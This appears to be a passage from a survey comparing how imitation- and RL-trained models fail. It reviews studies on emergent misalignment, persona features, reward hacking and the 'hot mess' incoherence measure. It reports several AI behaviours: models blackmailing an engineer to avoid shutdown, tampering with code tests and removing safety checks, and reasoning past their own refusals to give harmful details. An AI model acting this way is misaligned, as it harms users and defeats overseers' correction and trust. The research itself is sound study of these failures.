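*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to classifying the failures as breakdown or competent pursuit of a wrong goal. It uses the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In Sokoban, the SFT models learned to answer "up", "down", "left" or "right". In one test, the prompt required the numbers 1 to 4 instead, and the models' success rate fell to zero.

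To find out why, the researchers kept the new instructions in the prompt but scored the answers by the old names. The Qwen model solved 93% of the puzzles, close to its 98% under familiar conditions. So it could still solve Sokoban puzzles, but it kept using the old names despite the new instructions.

In one variation of the training, each example had different random words for the four moves, so the model had to read the instructions. In another, the SFT examples included written reasoning. The table gives the Qwen model's success rates.

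| Training | Familiar puzzles | Moves renamed 1 to 4 | Larger grid with two boxes | Moves renamed, old names scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 98% | 0% | 19% | 93% |
| SFT, answers only, varied names | 91% | 89% | 9% | 0% |
| SFT with reasoning | 100% | 80% | 28% | 3% |
| SFT with reasoning, varied names | 100% | 98% | 40% | 0% |
| RL after brief SFT with reasoning | 90% | 69% | 10% | 0% |

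When its training data varied the names and included written reasoning, SFT did better than RL in each of the first three tests. SFT's failure on renamed moves therefore came largely from training data in which the names never changed, much as the coin never moved during training in CoinRun.

The answer-only SFT model chose good moves but worded them in a way that had been right during training, so its failure doesn't look like a breakdown. Early in SFT, the models had still mostly followed new names, so a little tuning might have restored this ability. If so, the failure nearly meets the behavioural test for goal misgeneralization. As with Gopher's unnecessary question, the model kept its skill but followed a rule that no longer applied. One could also call the failure a habit of wording, because the model still tried to get the boxes onto the targets.

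In this experiment, the imitation-trained model competently did the wrong thing and the RL-trained model did not, which is the opposite of what is commonly expected. But the RL-trained model had first learned from written reasoning, and SFT with the same kind of reasoning had already reduced Qwen's use of the old names to 3%. The reasoning may explain the difference better than the training method does.

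In the card game, the answer-only Llama model also followed the old rule. It solved none of the problems when face cards counted as 5, but 68% when the researchers scored its answers as if face cards still counted as 10. The Qwen model, by contrast, solved 23% of the problems under the new rule and 1% under the old one, so most of its failures remain unexplained.

Written reasoning also made a large difference in the card game. With face cards worth 11, 12 and 13, Lin and colleagues' RL-trained Qwen model solved 80% of the problems, while Jin and colleagues' model solved about 20%. The two experiments differ in several ways, but in Lin and colleagues' version, SFT on examples with written reasoning reached 86% without any RL. The examples a model learned from before RL seem to have mattered more than whether it went through RL.

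### Longer training and better data

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, argue that earlier studies often judged SFT too soon, or used poor data or weak models. They trained base models for eight passes over about 20,000 maths problems with long reasoning written by a larger model. Performance on other subjects often fell at first and then recovered.

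In Ren and colleagues' experiments, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, fell from 55.2% to 30.8% after 20 training steps, then rose to 69.5% after 640. Jin and colleagues saw the reverse, an early peak and then a decline. The two results are compatible, because Jin and colleagues changed a rule that had been constant throughout training, while Ren and colleagues tested on new subjects where the same methods of reasoning still helped.

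At the low point, the Qwen3 model's answers on MMLU-Pro averaged 18,800 tokens, up from 1,100 before training. Models at this stage often kept exploring unproductive approaches. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, never got past this stage, which is a clear case of breakdown in an imitation-trained model. After training, its answers to coding problems averaged 28,900 tokens, close to the limit of 32,768, and it solved 7.0% of them, down from 9.1%. Ren and colleagues think weaker models imitate the length of the reasoning without learning the methods that make it useful.

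The same training also produced a coherent failure. The 14-billion-parameter model gave seriously harmful answers to 20.0% of harmful test requests before training and 53.7% afterwards. Typically, it started with a warning, reasoned that the answer was "for educational purposes" and then gave the harmful details. When the training solutions left out the long reasoning, the figure after training was only 23.3%. Ren and colleagues suspect that the reasoning examples strengthened a habit of working around obstacles, and that the model then treated its own refusal as an obstacle. If so, a model trained purely by imitation applied a useful skill where its designers did not want it. The researchers don't report how RL on the same problems affected these answers.

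They did compare the two methods on ability, using the same 14-billion-parameter model, maths problems and number of updates.

| Test | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 66.0% | 19.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 55.1% | 44.0% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 63.3% | 51.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | 74.4% | 70.9% |

SFT did better on all four, including the three outside maths. But the SFT model learned from a larger model's solutions, while the RL model learned only from its own attempts. The two runs also used different amounts of computation, and Ren and colleagues do not claim that SFT is generally better.

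Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, compared RL and SFT with matched amounts of data. RL on maths problems, with eight attempts at each problem, raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on 12 tests outside maths from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on a single correct solution per problem did not reach 43.8.

SFT came close to RL when trained on as many correct solutions as RL had produced, about 39,000. It caught up when the dataset also included 98,000 incorrect attempts, to match RL's total. The incorrect attempts may have helped because many contain correct intermediate steps. A dataset of the same total size, with 90% of its solutions from the RL-trained model and 10% from a larger model, produced better results than RL.

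Hou and colleagues attribute the improvement to rare solution methods, which larger datasets are more likely to include. They prove a version of this for a very small network. In the proof, each question has K correct answers, each linked to a different clue. RL rewards every correct answer equally, so the network learns them all about equally, whereas SFT trains it to match how often each answer appears in the data.

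Each test question contains only one kind of clue, and the RL-trained network nearly always gives the matching answer. The SFT-trained network does about as well if that answer made up at least 1 / log K of the training answers to the question. If the share was at most 1 / K, the SFT-trained network gives the matching answer with probability at most one half. For K = 100, these thresholds are about 22% and 1%.

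These results show that imitation can pass on abilities that generalise, but not that it would have produced them without RL. Much of Hou and colleagues' best data came from an RL-trained model, and Lin and colleagues used one to write their reasoning examples. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also tries to improve SFT through its data, by filtering the examples used to train models that handle both images and text.

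Some of the measured gap may also come from answer format. In Hou and colleagues' tests, a model trained by SFT on one solution per problem from the larger model scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45.7% for RL. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so blind guessing would score about 10%. A score of 1.1% suggests that the scoring program could not read most of the answers. Even the base model scored only 9.2%, although Ren and colleagues measured 34.8% for the same model. We can't tell from these scores alone whether a model lost its ability to reason or wrote its answers in the wrong place.

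### The missing experiment

None of these studies trains both an imitator and an RL agent in an environment where two goals fit the training data equally well, then classifies their failures as breakdown or competent pursuit of a wrong goal. CoinRun would suit such an experiment because researchers already know how RL agents fail there, and they know that agents trained by behavioral cloning can play new levels.

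The demonstrations would have to come from an expert that seeks the coin, such as an agent trained with coins in many places. If the expert had learned to go right instead, a clone that ran past the coin might have copied the expert's wrong goal. The researchers would record this expert only on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, then train a clone on the recordings and an RL agent on the same levels, with the same type of network and amount of experience. Offline RL on the recordings, and DAGGER with the same expert, would help separate the effect of rewards from that of practice.

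The test would put the coin somewhere other than its training position. The researchers could then use Langosco and colleagues' criteria to separate breakdowns (dying or getting stuck) from pursuit of a wrong goal (reaching the end without the coin). A second test with altered image contrast would show whether agents trained by the two methods also respond differently when their perception is disrupted.

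Suppose, for example, that each agent plays 1,000 levels with moved coins and produces these results.

| | Clone | RL agent |
|---|---|---|
| Dies or gets stuck | 300 | 40 |
| Reaches the end without the coin | 200 | 360 |
| All failures | 500 | 400 |
| Share of failures with a wrong goal | 40% | 90% |

The RL agent fails less often here, but pursues the wrong goal in a much larger share of its failures, as is commonly expected. This result would still need careful interpretation, because a clone that falls into a chasm may also have been heading for the wrong place. The researchers should also compare agents that play equally well when the coin is at the right-hand end. If the difference then disappeared, the clone's weaker skills would have caused it, not a different goal.

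A similar experiment with language models could build on Lin and colleagues' test with renamed moves. The SFT and RL models would have to start from the same checkpoint, and both or neither would have to write out their reasoning. Scoring each answer under both the new names and the old ones would show which models could no longer solve the puzzles and which were still solving them using the old names.

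## Fine-tuned language models outside their training tasks

The Sokoban models faced a familiar task with one changed rule. Users ask chatbots about things their fine-tuning never covered, which can make it hard to tell what kind of failure has occurred. Shah and colleagues reprint two models' responses to the question of how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. OpenAI's GPT-3, which had only been pretrained, continued with more questions, such as "How can I get away with murder?", instead of answering. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing.

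Pretraining had taught GPT-3 to continue text, and a web page that contains one such question may well contain a list of them. GPT-3's reply was therefore correct for the task it had learned, although it looks like a breakdown to anyone expecting an answer.

InstructGPT's reply looks like competent pursuit of a wrong goal. Shah and colleagues suspect that its fine-tuning consisted mostly of innocuous questions, for which "give an informative answer" and "give an informative answer if it is harmless" lead to the same replies. They call this a possible example of goal misgeneralization, because the feedback may have been at fault instead. During training, OpenAI told the people comparing answers to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. If those people would have preferred the advice on stealing, the model learned what they taught it. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed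 that the rewards for such answers were noisy, with some people preferring them and others not.

The pair fits the common expectation of an incoherent imitator and a competent RL-trained model less well than it first seems to. The imitator was not really incoherent, and the RL-trained model may not have misgeneralized.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found a clearer failure in models they had fine-tuned by imitation alone. The training data paired each of 6,000 requests for Python code with a reply containing an undisclosed security flaw. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes how the models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples.

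In the usual test, a model answers eight open-ended questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", and another language model grades the answers. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment with four models. GPT-4.1's average alignment score, out of 100, was 93.3 before fine-tuning, 93.6 after fine-tuning on secure code and 41.9 after fine-tuning on insecure code. The other three also scored lowest after insecure code, at 53.5 to 67.7. Secure code also lowered the scores of the two Qwen models, so part of their drop after insecure code may come from fine-tuning itself.

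Outside their training tasks, the fine-tuned models still give mostly fluent and relevant answers that sound like a recognisable kind of character, although imitators are expected to break down there. The models also keep their knowledge. Costa and Vicente found no statistically detectable loss on the MMLU exam questions in any of the four models.

Fine-tuning on harmless examples can also make a model misaligned. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, whereas a version trained to express popular tastes did not.

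Emergent misalignment fits the definition of goal misgeneralization only loosely. Shah and colleagues mean the term for models that received correct feedback, whereas here the experimenters supplied bad examples on purpose. But the models also praised Nazis, which nobody had trained them to do. The insecure code was consistent with both "write insecure code" and "harm the user", and the models' behaviour on other topics fits the second better.

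### The same failure from imitation and RL

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced this failure with both training methods at OpenAI. For SFT, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. An obviously wrong answer might tell someone never to see a doctor, while a subtly wrong one advised a person with nosebleeds to take aspirin before using the sauna.

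Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers from any field made it broadly misaligned, and subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect. Fine-tuning on correct answers did not make it misaligned. When a user needed cash quickly, one model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

For RL, the researchers used copies of o3-mini, a reasoning model. A grader rewarded some copies for insecure code or for inaccurate advice on health, law or cars, and rewarded others for good answers. Many of the copies rewarded for bad answers became misaligned, and none of those rewarded for good answers did. Some of the misaligned copies wrote in their chains of thought that they should answer as a "bad boy persona" or as DAN, a rule-breaking character from prompts that users write to get around a chatbot's restrictions.

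Imitation training gives a model thousands of complete bad answers to copy, while RL only scores each of the model's own attempts. Wang and colleagues infer from this that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

The researchers also trained "helpful-only" versions of o3-mini and GPT-4o, which had not been through safety training. RL made the helpful-only o3-mini much more misaligned than the ordinary one, while SFT affected the two versions of GPT-4o about equally. The researchers suggest that the starting model's behaviour matters more in RL because the model learns from its own attempts. But o3-mini and GPT-4o differ in many ways, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of the training method.

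The team also studied reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in how its work is judged. A model from the o3-mini family learned during RL to tamper with the tests that checked its code, and did so about 80% of the time by the end. GPT-4o learned similar tricks by imitating 6,000 examples. Neither model gave any misaligned answers on the main test, but imitation and RL again had similar side effects. Both models became more likely to answer confidently when they lacked the tools to find the answer, and to remove safety checks that got in the way of a task.

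In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL. According to Dubiński and colleagues, a model that was then trained further with human feedback was misaligned only in some contexts.

RL can also bring out behaviour that imitation put there. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, treat a fine-tuned model as a mixture of policies,

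π(y | x) = w₁π₁(y | x) + w₂π₂(y | x) + …,

where the weights w₁, w₂ and so on add up to 1. Suppose RL changes only the weights, and let rᵢ be the average reward that policy i earns on the training tasks. If each weight is a softmax of adjustable numbers ηᵢ, so that wᵢ is proportional to exp(ηᵢ), gradient ascent changes them at the rate

dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ(rᵢ − r̄),

where r̄ is the average reward of the whole mixture. The number ηᵢ rises for policies that earn more than this average and falls for those that earn less, and in the long run only the policies with the highest reward keep any weight. What they do on other tasks plays no part.

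The researchers built such a mixture in Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google. They fine-tuned it on answers from two invented characters, Alice and Bob. Alice answers multiple-choice questions labelled "Distribution: A" and refuses those labelled "Distribution: B", and Bob does the reverse. The fine-tuned model answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half. RL on questions labelled A then raised its accuracy on them from 40% to 63%, but lowered its accuracy on the same questions labelled B from 40% to zero.

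That drop to zero happened because the model now always answered as Alice, who refuses, not because it had lost the ability. SFT had already made this behaviour available, and RL selected it. The example is artificial and doesn't show how often ordinary fine-tuning creates such mixtures.

### What the coherence filters leave out

OpenAI's RL results come from selected versions of each model. As training went on, the models rewarded for bad answers became more misaligned and more incoherent. Wang and colleagues sorted unusable answers into four groups: garbled text, off-topic replies, refusals, and satire or absurdity. In one off-topic reply, a model returned a Python function to a user who wanted help with a hangover. In an absurd one, a model recommended defending a lawn with tactics from a role-playing game.

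The researchers used two limits to decide where to cut off training. Garbled and off-topic answers together had to stay below 5%, and all four groups together below 15%. For each RL run that learned to earn its reward for bad answers, they reported the last saved version within these limits. If that version gave an unusable answer, they replaced it with another sampled answer.

Resampling changes the results little at these levels. If 15% of a model's answers are unusable and 20% of the rest are misaligned, then 17% of all its answers are misaligned. Choosing an earlier version of the model can hide much more, because it leaves out everything that happened later in training. If a model was fluent and malicious partway through training but produced gibberish by the end, the results would include only the earlier version.

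The o3-mini model rewarded for wrong health advice collapsed during training. It never earned a high reward or became misaligned, so the researchers picked a version of it arbitrarily. Its misalignment score of zero looks the same on a chart as a well-behaved model's score.

The limits made sense because Wang and colleagues wanted to measure malice, and no developer would use a model whose answers are mostly incoherent. But the filtered results can't show what share of RL's failures are breakdowns. The GPT-4o models fine-tuned on wrong advice were coherent without filtering. Models trained for too long on code did need it, because they began to answer all sorts of questions with code. So incoherence was a greater problem in RL than in SFT on advice, the reverse of the common expectation, though the comparison is loose because the starting models differed.

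Fine-tuning GPT-4o to imitate text written by people also made it both incoherent and misaligned after only 5 to 10 training steps. Harmless text had nearly the same effect as harmful text. One model trained on ordinary Python functions gave incoherent answers 8% of the time and misaligned answers 2%. Asked how to keep a neighbour off the lawn, it suggested a polite request, then a sign, then urinating on the lawn every morning.

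The failure in these models is a breakdown caused by imitation. Misalignment fell below 1% once the researchers used their coherence limits to filter responses. They think the models were producing garbled and provocative text, some of which happened to be clear enough to count as malicious. When GPT-4o lightly reworded the training text first, the resulting models were less incoherent and less misaligned, which suggests that the text's unfamiliar style caused some of both problems.

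Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) report both kinds of failure in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful advice and collected 30 answers to each of the eight usual questions. A grader scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. Answers that scored below 50 for coherence counted as incoherent, and those that scored above 50 for coherence but below 30 for alignment counted as misaligned. Each table cell gives the misaligned share first and the incoherent share second.

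| Model | Medical advice | Legal advice | Security advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.9% / 7.5% | 23.8% / 11.3% | 27.1% / 17.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.7% / 8.2% | 21.3% / 7.9% | 26.7% / 17.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.5% / 7.1% | 16.7% / 12.9% | 18.8% / 15.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.0% / 5.4% | 25.4% / 7.1% | 27.1% / 3.8% |

After fine-tuning on good advice from the same fields, at most 0.4% of answers were misaligned and 0.8% to 7.5% were incoherent. Harmful advice therefore increased both failures, but misaligned answers were the majority in all 12 cases, at 55% to 88% of the two combined. This share of coherent failures is high for models fine-tuned purely by imitation, although the harmful training data made such failures likely.

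### Persona features

Wang and colleagues investigated why fine-tuning a model on bad car maintenance advice can lead it to recommend bank robbery. They examined GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features, many of which respond to a particular kind of content. They measured 2.1 million features on the test questions before and after fine-tuning and picked the 1,000 whose activity rose most. They then added these features to the model's activity one at a time and observed how its answers changed.

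The feature with the strongest effect, which the researchers call the toxic persona feature, responds most in pretraining text to quotations from morally questionable characters. In chats, it responds to prompts that ask the model to play a character without rules. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers. Several of the other influential features respond to sarcasm.

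"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" proposes that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, including malicious ones. On this account, fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, because this makes the training answers more probable, and the model becomes harmful on other topics because these characters also do other bad things. In one experiment that supports the claim about fine-tuning, adding the toxic persona feature to the original model, without any fine-tuning, lowered its loss on every set of wrong advice and raised it on nearly every set of correct advice.

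Vetter and colleagues tested this account on their four open models. In Gemma 3 27B, strengthening a single feature made 62% of answers misaligned while keeping incoherent answers to at most 10%. Fine-tuning had made no more than 35% misaligned. Randomly chosen features had almost no effect in the three models where they were tried. However, only a fifth of the features selected as promising caused misalignment, and those that caused it effectively did not always remove it effectively.

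A search of a million web documents for those that most activated the influential features found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably produce emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. The question-and-answer format or the machine-written phrasing must therefore matter as well as the villainous content.

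If the persona account is right, the contrast between imitation and RL matters somewhat less for language models, because they learn malicious characters by imitating human text, and fine-tuning by either method can then bring one of them out.

### Which training carries over

If bad examples misalign a model by serving as evidence that it is a bad character, providing another explanation for them should reduce the misalignment. Tan and colleagues put the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every example during fine-tuning and left it out during testing. Misalignment fell sharply, but the models still learned the narrow task, such as writing insecure code. The method also works for harmless traits. A model trained on Spanish answers in capital letters, with an instruction to always speak Spanish, later answered in English, but often still in capitals.

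Dubiński and colleagues found that this remedy and others can hide misalignment without removing it. They fine-tuned models on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful chats. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the usual questions. But when instructed to format its answers as Python strings, which resembled the training data, it gave misaligned answers to 25%. For GPT-4.1, the figures were at most about 2% and 43%.

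In another experiment, 20% of the training data was fish recipes with poisonous ingredients, and the rest was harmless recipes without fish. The resulting GPT-4o model never gave misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, but it gave them 4.3% of the time when asked how to make a quick buck "in the maritime industry".

Later training may repair a misaligned model only superficially. Wang and colleagues found that 35 steps of fine-tuning on secure code reduced a misaligned model's misalignment score to 0.1%, and the same amount of training on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. By the behavioural test, such a quick recovery suggests that the model could give good answers all along. But after Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned their insecure-code models on up to 10,000 helpful chats, cues from the code data could still bring the misalignment back.

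Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied how to make good behaviour carry over to situations outside training in *Teaching Claude Why*. They started from an earlier finding that AI models sometimes acted badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. According to a shorter Anthropic post with the same title, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in up to 96% of trials, and no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so in this test.

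Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) reports that Anthropic traces the blackmail mainly to internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. If Anthropic is right, the best-known example of a language model apparently pursuing a wrong goal came from imitation rather than RL.

Training on dilemmas similar to those in the test improved the models' scores on that test but not on separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues got better results by training on conversations in which the model advises a user facing an ethical dilemma, rather than being tempted to misbehave itself. Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, a news summary, reports that 3 million tokens of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of the test-like dilemmas.

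The same summary reports that training on responses that only showed the right behaviour cut the blackmail rate from 22% to 15%. Adding the ethical reasoning behind those same responses cut it to 3%. Written reasoning had also helped the Sokoban models cope with renamed moves. In both cases, imitation carried over much better when the training examples included reasoning.

### Does a persona amount to a goal?

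A malicious character would seem to have goals. If the fine-tuned models had acquired such a character, their behaviour should fit it across many kinds of prompt and persist through a long task, even when the models meet obstacles.

Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, tested the first of these. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 32B on six sets of bad examples and asked each resulting model 350 questions, repeating each question ten times. They also showed each model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI and asked which it resembled more.

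| Fine-tuning data | Chose the misaligned AI | Questions with a harmful answer in ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, extreme sports or bad medical advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Bad security advice | 0% | 97% |
| Bad legal advice | 0% | 92% |

The first three models' descriptions of themselves matched their behaviour. The other three gave harmful answers but identified with the aligned AI every time. When the insecure-code model was asked to pick its own answer from a pair, it recognised 97% of its harmless answers but only 14% of its harmful ones.

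The last column also makes the models look more consistently harmful than they are. If a model had an independent 10% chance of giving a harmful answer each time it was asked a question, about 65% of questions would get at least one harmful answer in ten tries. All six models produced fewer harmful answers in a single run than the table shows.

Costa and Vicente had their models answer moral questionnaires while playing 100 different characters, and repeated each question ten times. After training on insecure code, the models chose extreme ratings more often, and the stability of their repeated answers fell by 75% on average. But stability also fell by 60% after training on secure code, so most of the loss doesn't come from the code being insecure. Training on insecure code did make the swings larger. GPT-4o's ratings for the same question and character differed by at least four points on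 a six-point scale in 109 of 3,000 cases after insecure code, compared with two cases after secure code.

In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked models "Who are you?" 100 times. The original models gave nearly the same answer every time. Most of the emergently misaligned models gave many different answers and often failed to name themselves or their developer. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning destabilises the model's usual character rather than installing a coherent malicious one. Training two open models to confuse their own writing with another model's made the misalignment worse, which supports this view.

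Inconsistent self-descriptions are weak evidence that a model lacks a goal, because a model with a harmful goal would have a reason to call itself aligned. But a model hiding such a goal would be unlikely to suggest bank robbery to someone who needs money.

The dependence on cues is harder to reconcile with a single goal. A model that turns malicious when its answers have to look like Python code, but is otherwise helpful, has at most a goal that depends on the situation. The maze agent that sometimes headed for the cheese and sometimes for the corner seemed to have such goals. But that agent steered towards places, and researchers could redirect it by changing the location its network represented.

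Most tests of emergent misalignment grade single replies, which show little about whether a model steers toward an outcome. Even the tests that Tagade and colleagues call agentic, such as whether a model would frame a colleague to gain power, describe a situation without giving the model tools to act in it. MacDermott and colleagues advise measuring goals defined over outcomes, which matters here because a model can write malicious text without trying to bring anything about. A stronger test would give the model tools and a long task, block its first route to a harmful outcome, and check whether it looks for another.

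## Repeated sampling of reasoning models

Researchers can also look for a wrong goal by asking a model the same question many times and comparing its mistakes. A model that pursues a wrong goal should tend to make the same mistake each time, while a confused one should make different mistakes. Hägele and colleagues did this with reasoning models, which developers train by RL to think at length before they answer. The mistakes became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer, which is not what we would expect if their failures came mostly from wrong goals.

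### The survey behind the study

The study grew out of a 2023 essay by Sohl-Dickstein, one of its authors. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that more intelligent things tend to behave less coherently, and called this the hot mess theory. It contrasts with the common worry that a superintelligent AI would pursue a single wrong goal very consistently.

The evidence was a survey of 15 people. Four listed 60 AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five others ranked the entries by intelligence and the remaining six by coherence, without knowing the hypothesis. Entries that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence among living things, AI models and institutions alike.

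These rankings are opinions, and the raters may not have agreed on what coherence means. Their instructions asked both how well a single fixed goal explains a thing's behaviour and how much the thing undermines itself. A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* noted that the first question makes a thermostat look more coherent than Google. That may only mean that Google pursues more complicated goals.

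### Longer reasoning, less consistent mistakes

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3, all from 2025. The models answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU and from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. They also fixed bugs in real software (SWE-bench) and answered safety questions, such as whether they would accept changes to their training objectives.

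The 30 attempts at each MMLU and GPQA question used ten random sets of worked examples, with three attempts per set. The researchers let the Anthropic and OpenAI models give a probability for every option, so they did not have to pick one when uncertain. On SWE-bench, a model had up to 250 messages to fix a bug.

They then sorted the questions by how long the model reasoned on average or, in SWE-bench, by how many actions it took, and divided them into groups of equal size. Error-incoherence, the share of the error that comes from variation between attempts, rose with length for every model. In SWE-bench, it started lowest and rose most steeply for o3-mini. On GPQA, all sizes of Qwen3 followed nearly the same line, although the larger ones made fewer mistakes.

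On one safety question, about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two available answers almost every time. The researchers chose this example because the answers varied unusually widely, but such behaviour is hard to reconcile with a settled wish to stay switched on. When the models answered the safety questions in their own words instead of choosing from given options, their answers generally varied more in meaning after longer reasoning.

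Questions that prompted long reasoning were also harder, so difficulty could explain the result. To check this, the researchers split the attempts at each question at the median reasoning length. The two halves were about equally accurate, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer half. SWE-bench attempts with more actions showed the same pattern.

Differences in difficulty between questions are therefore not the whole explanation. But a model's uncertainty may cause both the longer reasoning and the inconsistent answers. The effect of reasoning budgets, settings that allow or tell a model to reason for longer, supports this interpretation. Larger budgets improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. If length alone made mistakes inconsistent, larger budgets should have increased error-incoherence.

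### Larger models

The researchers studied the effect of model size by grouping MMLU questions according to how long the largest Qwen3 model they tested, with 32 billion parameters, reasoned about them. Larger models were more accurate in every group, and their remaining mistakes on the easiest questions were more consistent. Error-incoherence on the hardest questions stayed the same or rose with size, though this trend was noisy.

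A model can improve and still become less consistent in its mistakes if its bias falls faster than its variance. Suppose a small model has a bias² of 0.30 and a variance of 0.30 on a set of hard questions, and a larger one has 0.10 and 0.20. Total error halves from 0.60 to 0.30, but error-incoherence rises from 0.50 to 0.67. In the Qwen3 results, bias fell at a similar rate in all groups, while variance fell much more slowly on the hardest questions than on the easy ones.

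### Averaging several answers

Averaging several answers to the same question reduces inconsistent mistakes. In one experiment, o4-mini answered every GPQA question 320 times, and its answers were averaged in batches of up to 32. As theory predicts, averaging E answers divided the variance by E and left the bias unchanged.

The model in the earlier example picks A, the right answer, 90% of the time and otherwise B, which gives it a bias² of 0.02 and a variance of 0.18. Averaging nine of its answers cuts the variance to 0.02, so error-incoherence falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and the total error from 0.20 to 0.04. A model that always gives the same wrong answer gains nothing from averaging. The method also does not suit an agent that takes irreversible actions, such as deleting a file, because those actions cannot be averaged.

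### Imitating an optimiser

Hägele and colleagues also wanted to know whether a model learns the right goal before it learns to pursue that goal reliably. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to copy a program that looks for the lowest point of the function

f(x) = ½ (x − b)ᵀ A (x − b).

Here x is a list of four numbers, b is the lowest point, and the matrix A makes the function slope much more steeply in some directions than in others. The program moved downhill in steps of fixed length from 20,000 random starting points. The transformers, which had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, learned to predict the program's next step digit by digit. Each transformer then ran on its own for 2,048 steps from 4,096 starting points.

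Error-incoherence rose during a run. Small models followed the right path at first but then stopped making progress, while larger ones followed it for longer and ended closer to the target. Bias fell much faster than variance as model size increased. The researchers conclude that the models learned the correct objective faster than they learned to carry out long sequences of steps.

These transformers learned by behaviour cloning, so the study's clearest evidence that larger models make less consistent mistakes comes from imitation, not RL. That evidence fits the view that imitation-trained models drift off course as their errors compound. However, the training data contained only one function to minimise, so the models had no competing goal to learn.

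The variance also has a different meaning here. The transformers always chose their most probable next digit, so they would repeat the same path from the same starting point. Their variance measures how end points differ between starting points, whereas the language models' variance measures how answers to one question differ between attempts.

### Objections and replies

The critical forum post first objects to the word "incoherence", because a broken model that gives the same output for every input would count as perfectly coherent. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would make almost no errors, yet its error-incoherence would be above 99.9%. The critic sees no reason to conclude that such a model would not pursue harmful goals.

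Replying under *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, one of the study's authors agreed about the broken model but maintained that a high score would still be reassuring, because any goal the model pursued that it wasn't trained for would vary from one occasion to the next. But a model whose errors are rare and mostly scattered could still make a consistent and harmful one.

In an earlier reply, an author conceded that "coherence" had caused confusion and proposed the more exact "cross-sample error-consistency". The team then revised its blog post and the paper, which appeared at ICLR 2026 and now uses "error-incoherence". The same reply lists two other kinds of coherence that the study did not measure: how few errors a model makes, and whether the errors within a single attempt are related. The second matters a great deal for goals, because an agent that picked a different harmful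 aim on each attempt and pursued it skilfully to the end would make inconsistent errors across attempts but would not be confused. Another post, *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, also argues that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

The critic also objects that, in most of the experiments, mistakes became more consistent with model size or stayed equally consistent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly only in the hardest. The author replies that two of the three settings, the survey and the transformers that copy an optimiser, show a clear link between capability and inconsistent errors, and that results are mixed only for the language models. But the survey records opinions and the transformers are tiny imitators, so the result is mixed for the systems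 that matter most. The revised blog post by Hägele and colleagues calls the relationship inconsistent.

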